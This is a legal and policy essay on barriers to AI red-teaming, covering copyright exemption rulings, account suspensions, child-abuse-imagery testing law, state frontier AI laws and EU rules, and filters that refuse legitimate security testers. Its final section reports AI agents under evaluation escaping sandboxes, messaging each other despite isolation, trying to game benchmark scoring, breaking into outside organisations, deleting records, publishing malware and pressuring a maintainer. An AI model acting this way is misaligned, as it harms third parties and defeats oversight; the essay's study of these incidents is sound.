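In 2023, Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside security testers, supported the request, as did an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council and academics at MIT, Princeton and Stanford, including Longpre. They wanted the exemption to cover research on AI "trustworthiness", which would also include discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs.

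The opponents included the organizations that license the digital locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that an exemption for AI systems would let people break the locks on films, because manufacturers were building AI into televisions and disc players. Trade groups for film, music, video games and news made a stronger objection. They said that the researchers had not identified a lock they needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot waive. Their lawyer, Steven Englund, told a hearing that "nothing else is going to matter" if fear of breaking those terms was killing projects.

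NTIA, which the Copyright Office must consult, supported the exemption in September 2024. The next month, the head of the Copyright Office recommended refusing it. The Librarian of Congress accepted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

The Copyright Office agreed that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. It refused the exemption because it concluded that section 1201 wasn't what stood in the researchers' way. The Office considered whether each barrier that the researchers had described controls access to a copyrighted work, and whether they were bypassing it:

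- **Accounts.** A password system is a typical lock. But a researcher who signs up again after a suspension enters a valid password, and most trial courts have held that using a valid password, even without permission, is not circumvention.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. They don't require the user to supply anything to get in. A researcher who slows down to stay within the limit is complying with it.
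- **Safety restrictions.** A "near infinite variety" of prompts gets past the filters, so the filters don't control access to the system. The Office also saw no evidence that a model processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt.

NTIA agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreak prompts. Their conclusions on the main activities were:

| What the tester does | Copyright Office | NTIA |
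|---|---|---|
| Breaks the terms of service while using a valid account | Not circumvention | Probably not circumvention |
| Opens a new account after a suspension | Not circumvention | Not circumvention |
| Gets around a rate limit by the means described to the Office | Probably not circumvention | Probably not circumvention |
| Uses a jailbreak prompt to reveal a hidden system prompt | Probably not circumvention | Circumvention, if a safeguard was protecting it |
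| Breaks into the login system | Could be circumvention | Could be circumvention |

NTIA's argument about system prompts is plausible. A system prompt is a text that may be protected by copyright, and a company may train its model not to reveal it. A jailbreak prompt that reveals the text gives the tester access to a work that the company normally withholds. The argument is weaker for a test that only makes the model produce a new insult, because the insult isn't a work that the company was withholding.

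### Was the refusal a defeat?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning "actually good news" for researchers. An exemption lasts only three years at a time, whereas conduct outside the ban needs no exemption. The Office also worried that granting an exemption could imply that similar tests it didn't cover were illegal.

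But testers can rely on the Office's conclusions less than they could have relied on an exemption. The conclusions don't bind a court, and the Office based them on what it called a thin record. It also considered only models that companies run on their own servers. A tester who buys a device and decrypts a model stored inside it is probably circumventing a lock in the ordinary sense. The existing exemption for security research would protect her if she were looking for a security flaw and met its other conditions, but it might not if she were looking for bias.

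As a compromise, NTIA had suggested that the Copyright Office interpret the security exemption to include some research on harmful outputs. The Office declined, partly because nobody had asked to expand that exemption through the proper procedure. It added that the change probably wouldn't help, since most of the researchers wanted to test companies' servers without permission, which that exemption doesn't cover.

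The two agencies also disagreed about the evidence that the law deterred research. One study the researchers cited had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspensions. In another case, Midjourney banned an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted images, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. The Copyright Office pointed out that neither example involved a threat under section 1201. NTIA gave more weight to researchers' statements that the law worried them, and to an open letter in which more than 350 academic researchers said that fear of account suspensions and legal reprisal was chilling independent evaluation.

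The Copyright Office was right that these examples don't show that section 1201 caused the problem. The Office said it didn't necessarily need a lawsuit or a threatening letter, but it wanted at least one specific project that someone had dropped because of the ban. The researchers didn't provide one, though abandoned projects rarely leave a record.

Even with better evidence, the Office would have had "significant reservations" about the version NTIA proposed. Earlier exemptions mostly concerned works and devices that people had obtained lawfully, whereas this one would have applied mainly to other people's servers. Running a large model costs money, so heavy unauthorized testing could make it harder for a company to offer free or cheap access. This is a fair objection to unlimited testing, though limiting the number of requests would address much of it.

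### The 2027 round

The Copyright Office told the researchers they could return with better evidence in the next round. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due on August 24, 2026. On October 28, the Office published a notice that grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, opponents' comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

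Probably none of the ten classes concerns AI research. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an article in an investors' newsletter, mentions classes on captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* (Van der Sar) describes a group of petitions about replacement copies of films and shows. Neither account mentions AI testing, though they don't list all ten classes. If nobody filed a petition on AI testing by the August deadline, researchers will have to wait for the round that ends in 2030.

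Besides the exemption for security research, the Copyright Office plans to renew two others that let academic researchers at nonprofit institutions analyze large collections of texts and films. Gayed quotes the Office as confirming that these researchers may break digital locks to compile data sets for training AI models. A university team could therefore have an express exemption to break locks when compiling a model's training data, but would have to rely on the Office's interpretation of section 1201 to test a company's finished model.

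### Terms of service and suspended accounts

AI companies' terms usually prohibit the requests that a red team needs to make. A ban on asking for hateful text, for example, also applies to someone testing whether the model will produce it. Companies have good reason for these rules, which let them stop misuse quickly by suspending accounts. But a company can also suspend a tester whose results would embarrass it.

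In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues published an audit of the policies of seven AI developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked whether each offered access for researchers, legal protection for testing, and an explanation or appeal when it suspended an account. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. The audit found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

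The team also knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. It withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had other reasons. The team was also studying rules that affected its own work. Its findings about the companies' written policies are more reliable than its reports of how often they suspended accounts, because anyone could check those findings against the published policies.

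Some companies had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as leaked passwords or unauthorized access to another person's account. They did not protect a researcher who reported that the model gave dangerous medical advice. Several companies also ran programs that gave selected researchers better access, but the team complained that these programs often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. People with contacts at a company seemed to have a better chance of getting in.

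When a company suspends a tester's account, it stops her test and any other research her laboratory runs on that account. Suppose she thinks a test has a one-in-five chance of leading to a suspension, and replacing the account would cost her team $10,000 in lost time. Her expected loss is $2,000, four times the expected loss from a lawsuit in the earlier example. The company can suspend her without a lawyer or a judge, and an exemption from a hacking or copyright law wouldn't prevent it.

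Suspensions can also affect what researchers choose to study. Longpre and colleagues wrote that researchers tended to investigate milder problems because testing for the most offensive or dangerous outputs was more likely to get them into trouble. Others shared their results only with small groups of colleagues because they didn't know what they could safely publish. These observations came from informal discussions among the team and its colleagues, which left out people who had avoided the field altogether. They suggest that counting canceled projects would miss part of the harm.

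A company could also sue for breach of contract, though it would have to show what the breach had cost it. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if their copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". According to the Copyright Office, Midjourney also added a rule against using its service to try to violate other people's intellectual property rights, with possible penalties including legal action. It added the rule after the artist first reported his results. Testing whether an image generator copies protected characters requires trying to make it do so, so a tester could break that rule even if she never sold or reused an image.

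Some companies have loosened their policies since the audit began. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the team thought the limits were still unclear. In August 2024, Anthropic invited selected testers to look for jailbreaks in return for rewards. Such a program gives participants clear permission, but the company chooses who takes part and what they test, so it does little to help someone who wants to investigate a problem the company would rather not discuss.

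### When the test itself is a crime

The clearest legal obstacle to red-teaming is the law against creating child sexual abuse imagery. Because the law prohibits creating this material at all, a company's permission doesn't protect people who test whether its AI model can produce it. If the model's safeguards fail, the tester may have created an illegal image, whether they work for the company or outside it.

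US federal law on child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a photograph of a real child, and images altered to show an identifiable child. Someone who possesses fewer than three such images has a defense if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police. This might protect a person who comes across an image by accident, but it suits safety testing poorly because a test may involve many attempts and the defense applies to possessing images, not producing them.

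The law on images of entirely fictional children is less certain. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on images that only appeared to show real children, and Congress responded with narrower rules. A developer might therefore have a constitutional argument about some test images. But it can't know in advance whether an image will resemble an actual child, and few companies would want to make that argument at a criminal trial.

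Researchers at Stanford University have found that legal risk hinders this kind of testing. A developer that wants to release an image generator responsibly needs to know whether its safeguards work, but testing them directly could expose its employees to prosecution. People who want the images for themselves have already accepted that risk, so they may discover a weakness before the developer does.

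The need for testing has grown quickly. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of such abuse. The British government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that this was an increase of 26,385%, which implies that the foundation identified 13 the year before. The foundation also found a web page with links to AI models adapted to reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims.

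It was already illegal in Britain to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. The new Act also makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply an image generator optimized to produce them, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. According to the factsheet, the offense is aimed at people who adapt models for this purpose and will not criminalize AI developers. But that assurance concerns only the new offense, so a developer whose test produced an illegal image could still be at risk under the older laws.

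Parliament therefore included a "technology testing defence" in the Act. It lets the responsible Secretary of State permit "relevant organisations" to possess these generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what they can do to prevent future crimes. When ministers announced the plan in November 2025, they said they wanted to authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and that experts would help design safeguards for the testing. They presented the plan as a way to check whether models could generate abuse imagery, so the permission would need to cover both the generator and any images a test produced.

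The Act protects testers only once the minister has used the power and decided who qualifies and under what conditions. The factsheet, published on May 11, 2026, doesn't name any authorized testers or say when the defense will take effect. It mentions separate defenses for Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the intelligence agencies. An independent researcher who tests a model would have no protection unless she worked with an organization the minister had approved.

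Requiring advance approval is easier to justify for testing whether AI models will produce child sexual abuse material than for ordinary security research. Someone who finds a flaw in a hospital's website can describe it without keeping any patient records, but when a model's safeguards fail in one of these tests, the model produces the illegal material itself. An image may depict a real child, who would be harmed if it leaked. Approval also lets the police quickly check a collector's claim that he was only testing a model, and the government can make secure storage and prompt deletion conditions of approval. But if a minister approves only a few organizations, many models could go untested.

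Longpre and colleagues proposed that the US government publish clear guidelines on testing whether models generate illegal content and, where appropriate, create safe harbors for such testing. They suggested that the Justice Department could issue a statement like its 2022 policy on security research, though it would have the same limits as that policy. They acknowledged that testers might not be able to rely on the protection unless Congress wrote it into law.

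## What do the new frontier AI laws do to testers?

California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have enacted frontier AI laws since September 2025. None of these laws criminalizes testing or gives testers a safe harbor. They could still hinder testers indirectly, because companies that must guard against AI-driven cyberattacks have one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking. But companies were refusing such requests before the laws existed, and the laws have probably led to few additional refusals so far.

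### What the laws require

The laws of California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical. New York and Illinois adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and, for most duties, $500 million in annual revenue. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, few companies had publicly disclosed using that much computing power, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)*.

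Besides reporting on new models and serious incidents, large developers have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it uses outsiders to check both.

Connecticut's law is much narrower. The section on frontier developers in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) only protects employees who report dangers, although disclose.io's August 2026 analysis, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, lists Connecticut among the states that require a safety framework. Two law firms' summaries fit the narrower reading. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) describes that part of the law as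 whistleblower protections, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* counts Illinois, which acted after Connecticut, as only the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; replacement text March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 | May 27, 2026 |
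| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | October 1, 2026 |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1,000 |

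Testers have no duties under these laws unless they also develop frontier models. A borderline case is a tester who downloads a very large model and trains it a little further to see whether its safeguards can be removed. She probably doesn't become a frontier developer under California's law, which defines a developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations, because she has used only a tiny fraction of that amount. There is a weak argument that she does, because the law counts both the original training and any later training toward the total.

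The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI models. Independent researchers have no such exemption, as disclose.io points out. This matters little because hardly any of them could afford to train a model the law covers.

Some provisions may help testers. In all four states, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. Three of the states require a report with each new model, and this exemption lets a company give testers early access before publishing the report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* extends the exemption to outsiders researching the model. The three states that require reports also require developers to give the public a way to contact them.

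These three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an outside tester shows that a safeguard doesn't work as the company described it, the attorney general may have a case. This makes the tester's findings more powerful, but it also gives the company a reason to deny testers access.

Another section of Connecticut's law addresses one of testers' main complaints, the unexplained suspension of accounts. Since October 1, 2026, a company that sells AI subscriptions to Connecticut residents has had to tell them, before they sign up, what limits it may impose in response to their conduct and whether it can cut off their access. The section gives testers no right to appeal a suspension, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

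### How quickly the states acted

California's bill took almost nine months, from January 7 to September 29, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). But MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the duties on frontier developers were added only in July. The Assembly passed the bill about two months later, on September 12, though California had been debating the idea since 2024. In September of that year, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, and commissioned an expert report whose recommendations shaped the new text.

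New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. Legislators introduced the agreed replacement on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Because the law doesn't take effect until 2027, no company ever had to comply with the first version. A late start date gives legislators time to repair a law before it binds anyone, a protection researchers never had under the older hacking statutes.

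The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced the entire text of an existing bill with the AI act. Both chambers had passed the bill by May 29, 2026, and the governor signed it on July 6. Connecticut's governor signed his state's law 26 days after the legislature passed it.

New York and Illinois could move quickly partly because they copied California. Their definitions of catastrophic risk repeat California's almost word for word. Copying spares companies three different sets of rules, but it also spreads any mistakes in the original. California's law lists cyberattacks among the dangers that companies must plan for but doesn't define the term, and neither do the other two states' laws.

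### From a safety duty to a refused request

The main risk to testers is that the laws will make usage filters stricter, though disclose.io labels this an inference. Suppose a hospital hires a tester to break into its patient portal, and she asks an AI model to help write a program that exploits a flaw. The company that runs the model can't see her contract with the hospital, so it can't tell her request from an attacker's.

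The laws give the company several reasons to refuse her. In California, New York and Illinois, its framework must describe how it applies "mitigations" to catastrophic risks, including autonomous cyberattacks. The statutes don't specify which mitigations to use, so companies are likely to look to official guidance. In a January 2025 draft, NIST, the federal standards agency, suggests training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and monitoring accounts. NIST concedes that these methods may not reliably distinguish security research from misuse. It also suggests giving "verified organizations and developers" early access to a model's ability to find flaws. An independent tester would probably be among the last to get access.

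Once a company puts a filter in its framework, it has to follow that framework. In New York and Illinois, the penalty for not doing so is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The company may loosen the filter, but if the change is material, it has to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. It faces no penalty for refusing a legitimate tester.

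A simple model shows how such a penalty could change a company's decision. The company does better by refusing a type of request if

q × H > (1 − q) × V

where q is the share of these requests that come from attackers, H is what helping an attacker costs the company on average, and V is what it earns from serving a legitimate user. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, helping him costs the company $10,000 on average, and each legitimate request earns it $2. The expected cost of answering is $1 per request, so the company answers. If a new law raises the cost of helping an attacker to $30,000, the expected cost is $3 and the company refuses. It then turns away 9,999 legitimate users for every attacker.

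The company's calculation leaves out what the public loses when a hospital's flaws go unfound, and most of what the public loses in an attack. If the average attacker in this example did $100,000 of damage to other people, refusing would save the public $10 per request, and the filter would be worth having unless the average legitimate request was worth more than that. Filters can therefore be good policy even when they frustrate testers, especially filters on the few abilities that could cause a disaster.

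The laws don't force companies to use blunt filters, either. A company could ask customers for proof of permission, or it could write an exception for authorized testing into its framework and comply with the law by following that framework. This flexibility is part of the case for the laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

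### Why the high thresholds don't settle the matter

The three framework laws concern incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A pending Michigan bill would set the casualty threshold at 100. No ordinary penetration test comes close to causing that much harm, and disclose.io accepts that the laws, read literally, do not cover ordinary security research.

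But a company has to decide whether to answer a request before it knows how much damage will follow. California's law therefore requires the framework to address whether a model has *capabilities* that could pose a catastrophic risk. A model that can find an unknown flaw in one hospital's portal for a tester may also find it in hundreds of hospitals for an extortionist. If the company restricts that capability, the tester loses it too. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 100 wouldn't help the tester, because the worst attack a company can imagine would exceed either number.

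The thresholds do narrow the laws in other ways. They give a company no reason to block someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse housing advice to Black users, because bad housing advice isn't a catastrophic risk. The laws also exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, so a company can let its model explain a published flaw without having to treat the explanation as a catastrophic risk. This exclusion is less useful to researchers looking for undiscovered flaws, which are the most valuable to find.

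The same problem affects people who test the AI models themselves. The laws also list expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a red-teamer has to ask it, and her question looks like a terrorist's. The hospital's tester can show permission from the owner of the system she is attacking, but only the AI company can give the red-teamer permission, because she is testing its product.

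### Have filters become stricter?

The best evidence that filters hinder defenders comes from July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in to its systems. Its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them, even though Hugging Face had every right to examine its own systems. The staff ran a downloadable model on their own machines instead.

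The episode doesn't show that a law was responsible, and disclose.io uses it to argue that filters came before the laws. But disclose.io is wrong to say that it happened before most of the state measures existed. California's law had been in force for six months by then, and the governors of New York and Connecticut had already signed theirs.

The evidence that filters came before the laws is stronger. In March 2024, more than a year before California wrote its framework duty, Longpre and colleagues described suspensions of researchers' accounts. California's legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, found that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. A law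 that requires what companies already do is unlikely to change their filters much.

The fines are also small, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that has to publish a framework. Lost customers, lawsuits and bad publicity after a major attack would cost far more, and companies faced those costs before the laws passed.

Other decisions have restricted access more directly. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which reportedly could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. On June 12, according to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Such a directive shuts out foreign testers completely, however a state defines cyberattack.

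To measure the laws' effect, researchers could send a fixed set of authorized security requests to models from companies above and below the $500 million line, before and after a law takes effect. The most informative date for this comparison has passed, because California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's will take effect a year later, but the large companies already have to comply with California's, so any further change may be small. Companies also replace their models every few months, which would make it hard to attribute a change in refusals to a law.

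The laws may have more effect on whether companies relax their filters later. A company that finds its filter refuses too many hospital testers must now consider how a looser version would look to a state attorney general after an attack. disclose.io likewise writes that the bills add "a reason never to loosen" the filter. Evidence of this would be even harder to find, because it would consist of changes companies decided not to make.

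### One penetration test under three definitions

A company's lawyers have to decide which uses of a model the framework should treat as dangerous, and the statutes' wording can affect that decision. There are three main versions:

- The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) covers "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model".
- California, New York and Illinois cover a model that carries out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
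- Connecticut has the same condition about human oversight but also defines a cyberattack. The attacker must access a system without authorization, or go beyond the authorization given, *and* impair the integrity or availability of data or a system.

Suppose the hospital's tester gives an AI agent the address of the patient portal and tells it to find a way in. The hospital has authorized the test in writing, but only for the portal. The table shows whether what happens next would fit each text's description of a cyberattack, leaving aside the amount of harm.

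| What happens | Michigan bill | California, New York and Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester approves each of the agent's steps | Possibly, because the model assisted | No, because a person supervised | No |
| The agent works alone overnight and stays within the portal | Possibly | Possibly | No, because the hospital authorized the access |
| The agent works alone, strays into a supplier's server and only reads records | Probably | Probably | No, because it impaired nothing |
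| The agent works alone, strays into the supplier's server and corrupts records | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Yes |

Michigan's wording is the worst for testers, because it covers any help from a model. A tester who uses a model to sort scan results is in the same position as a tester who lets an agent attack the portal by itself. Her best argument would be that "cyberattack" ordinarily means something hostile, so a test the hospital ordered isn't one. A court might well agree, but the bill doesn't define the word, and a cautious company may not want to rely on that reading.

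California's version protects a tester who keeps control of her tools, but it doesn't say how much supervision is enough. That makes it unclear whether the law covers the overnight run. The tester chose the target, set the limits and could have stopped the agent, which may be meaningful oversight even if she was asleep. As more of this work moves to agents that run for hours without instructions, the law will protect fewer testers.

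Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack excludes an authorized test even if nobody supervised it. The definition also excludes more than disclose.io mentions when praising it for including authorization. Because a cyberattack must also involve damage or disruption, the definition excludes a researcher who enters a system without permission, looks around and changes nothing. It also excludes a thief who copies a million patient records and leaves the originals intact, although the law's separate reference to theft may cover him.

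This definition has little effect on filters, however, because Connecticut doesn't require a safety framework. It mainly helps decide which employees' warnings the law protects. If another state put the same wording into a framework law, a company's lawyers would have a good reason to allow authorized tests. But the company would still need another way to find out whether a customer's test was authorized.

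### What the laws do for outside evaluators

Legislators have repeatedly proposed requiring companies to submit to outside evaluation and then dropped the idea. CSIS reports that New York's original RAISE bill included this requirement, but it met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed law. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Large developers in both states now only have to describe how they use third parties and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess each new model. A company could apparently comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

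From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The company and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must check whether the company has complied with its duties under the law, such as publishing a framework and following it. Morrison Foerster calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", but an auditor could complete one without ever trying to make the model misbehave. The law also lets the company restrict note-taking and require confidentiality, which is reasonable for trade secrets but means the public will see only a redacted report.

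The European Union's rules cover more models because their threshold for the most capable ones is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. They also address dangers such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The EU's AI Act has exclusions for research, but they do little for people who test released products. Article 2 excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The exclusions free researchers from duties under the Act, but they don't give anyone permission to test a company's chatbot or a defense to a charge under a national hacking law.

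The Act requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, though, as CSIS notes, it doesn't require them to use outside testers. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results.

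In return, evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

None of the four American laws contains a comparable promise. The ban on technical retaliation is especially useful because it should cover account suspensions. But companies choose whether to sign the code, and they select the evaluators by criteria they write themselves. The promise probably doesn't cover a tester who opens an ordinary account without applying, and it doesn't bind prosecutors.

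### The bills still pending

A bill in Congress could replace much of the state legislation. On July 23, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would set duties for developers based on their size, including model cards (published descriptions of a model) and risk-management frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's full name includes the words "independent evaluation".

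Under the bill, no state "may adopt or enforce" a law that imposes new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. This could override the state definitions of a cyberattack. disclose.io found no provision for security research in the text. If the bill passed in this form, testers would lose Connecticut's definition as a precedent in force and gain nothing in its place. The Trump administration also wants to override state AI laws, and an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court.

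The bill has made little visible progress. The latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) still described the federal government as grappling with how to regulate these models, and suggested that it learn from California's experience.

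Several state bills were also open when disclose.io checked them on August 24, 2026:

| Bill | Latest known step | What it would mean for testers |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | In a House committee since March 19, 2026 | Companies would plan for any cyberattack that a model "assisted" |
| Illinois HB 3506 | In the House Rules Committee since April 2025 | Same wording as Michigan's, although Illinois has since enacted SB 315 |
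| Massachusetts H 5576 and S 3228 | House and Senate negotiating since July 30, 2026 | The Senate version would require an independent evaluation of each catastrophic risk at least every 120 days |
| New York S 10373 | In a Senate committee; the session closes at the end of 2026 | Companies would hire outside verifiers, who would need state accreditation from 2029 |
| New York S 10456 | In the same committee | A regulator could set minimum standards for safety frameworks after consulting researchers |

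A New Jersey bill would set a lower threshold of 25 deaths but doesn't mention cyberattacks, so it would give companies less reason to filter security work. In Pennsylvania, two legislators had circulated a memo seeking support for a bill but had not published its text.

The Massachusetts and New York proposals would create more work for outside evaluators, mostly for established organizations. State accreditation makes it easier for a company to trust an evaluator it doesn't know with confidential material. But independent testers may be unable to afford it, which is also a drawback of the credential that British officials proposed for their hacking law. The New York bill concerns who may verify a company's compliance, not who may use its models, but companies could come to require accreditation for both.

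A companion to Michigan's bill comes closest to threatening testers directly. HB 4667 would create new felonies, with mandatory prison sentences, for the criminal use, development or distribution of AI systems, according to the Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy-handed and punitive regulatory approach*, which opposes both bills. A tester who has the owner's permission would face little risk under such a law. But testing a system without permission can already violate a hacking law, even if the tester means well. If the new felonies covered any crime committed with an AI system, using an AI agent for such a test could lead to a mandatory prison sentence.

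## What if a safety test itself does damage?

People who argue for protecting testers usually assume that a test does much less harm than the flaw it finds. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of organizations that had not agreed to take part. Hacking laws are hard to apply to these cases because they mostly require intent, and the companies running the tests apparently didn't intend the break-ins. California has sued OpenAI under broader laws instead. Such suits give AI companies a reason to contain their tests, but may also discourage them from looking for accidents or disclosing them.

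### Tests that reached outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, because a model that refuses to hack reveals little about its ability. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion itself days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

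OpenAI then let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and agents working on them had started looking for ways to cheat. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas early accounts had said they were trying to steal the answers.

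OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that the company's models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In one case, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had also been reckless and had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real.

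A government tester had a similar accident. The UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model it was testing in July had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

These accidents complicate the case for legal protection. Halderman could study the Sony BMG discs without entering anyone else's computer. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to test its own models, but Hugging Face bore the damage. A law that protected everything done during a good-faith safety test could leave the victims without a remedy against one of the world's richest companies. Independent testers who use AI agents can also harm third parties. If a hospital hires a tester and her agent strays into a supplier's server and corrupts records, the supplier has a fair claim to compensation, which she may be unable to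 pay.

Banning such tests would also be dangerous. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. If a model has these tendencies, its developer needs to find out before customers do, preferably in an environment the model can't leave.

### Who is liable when a model breaks in?

A model can't be a defendant, so courts have to decide whether the people or companies behind it are responsible. The basic offense under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires intentional access without authorization. OpenAI told its agents to attack practice targets but says it never told them to attack Hugging Face.

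Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to another offense in the Act, which covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. In *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, they argue that a company might be reckless if it switched off a hacking model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the outside. But recklessness about the damage is not enough for the offense, because the access must also be intentional.

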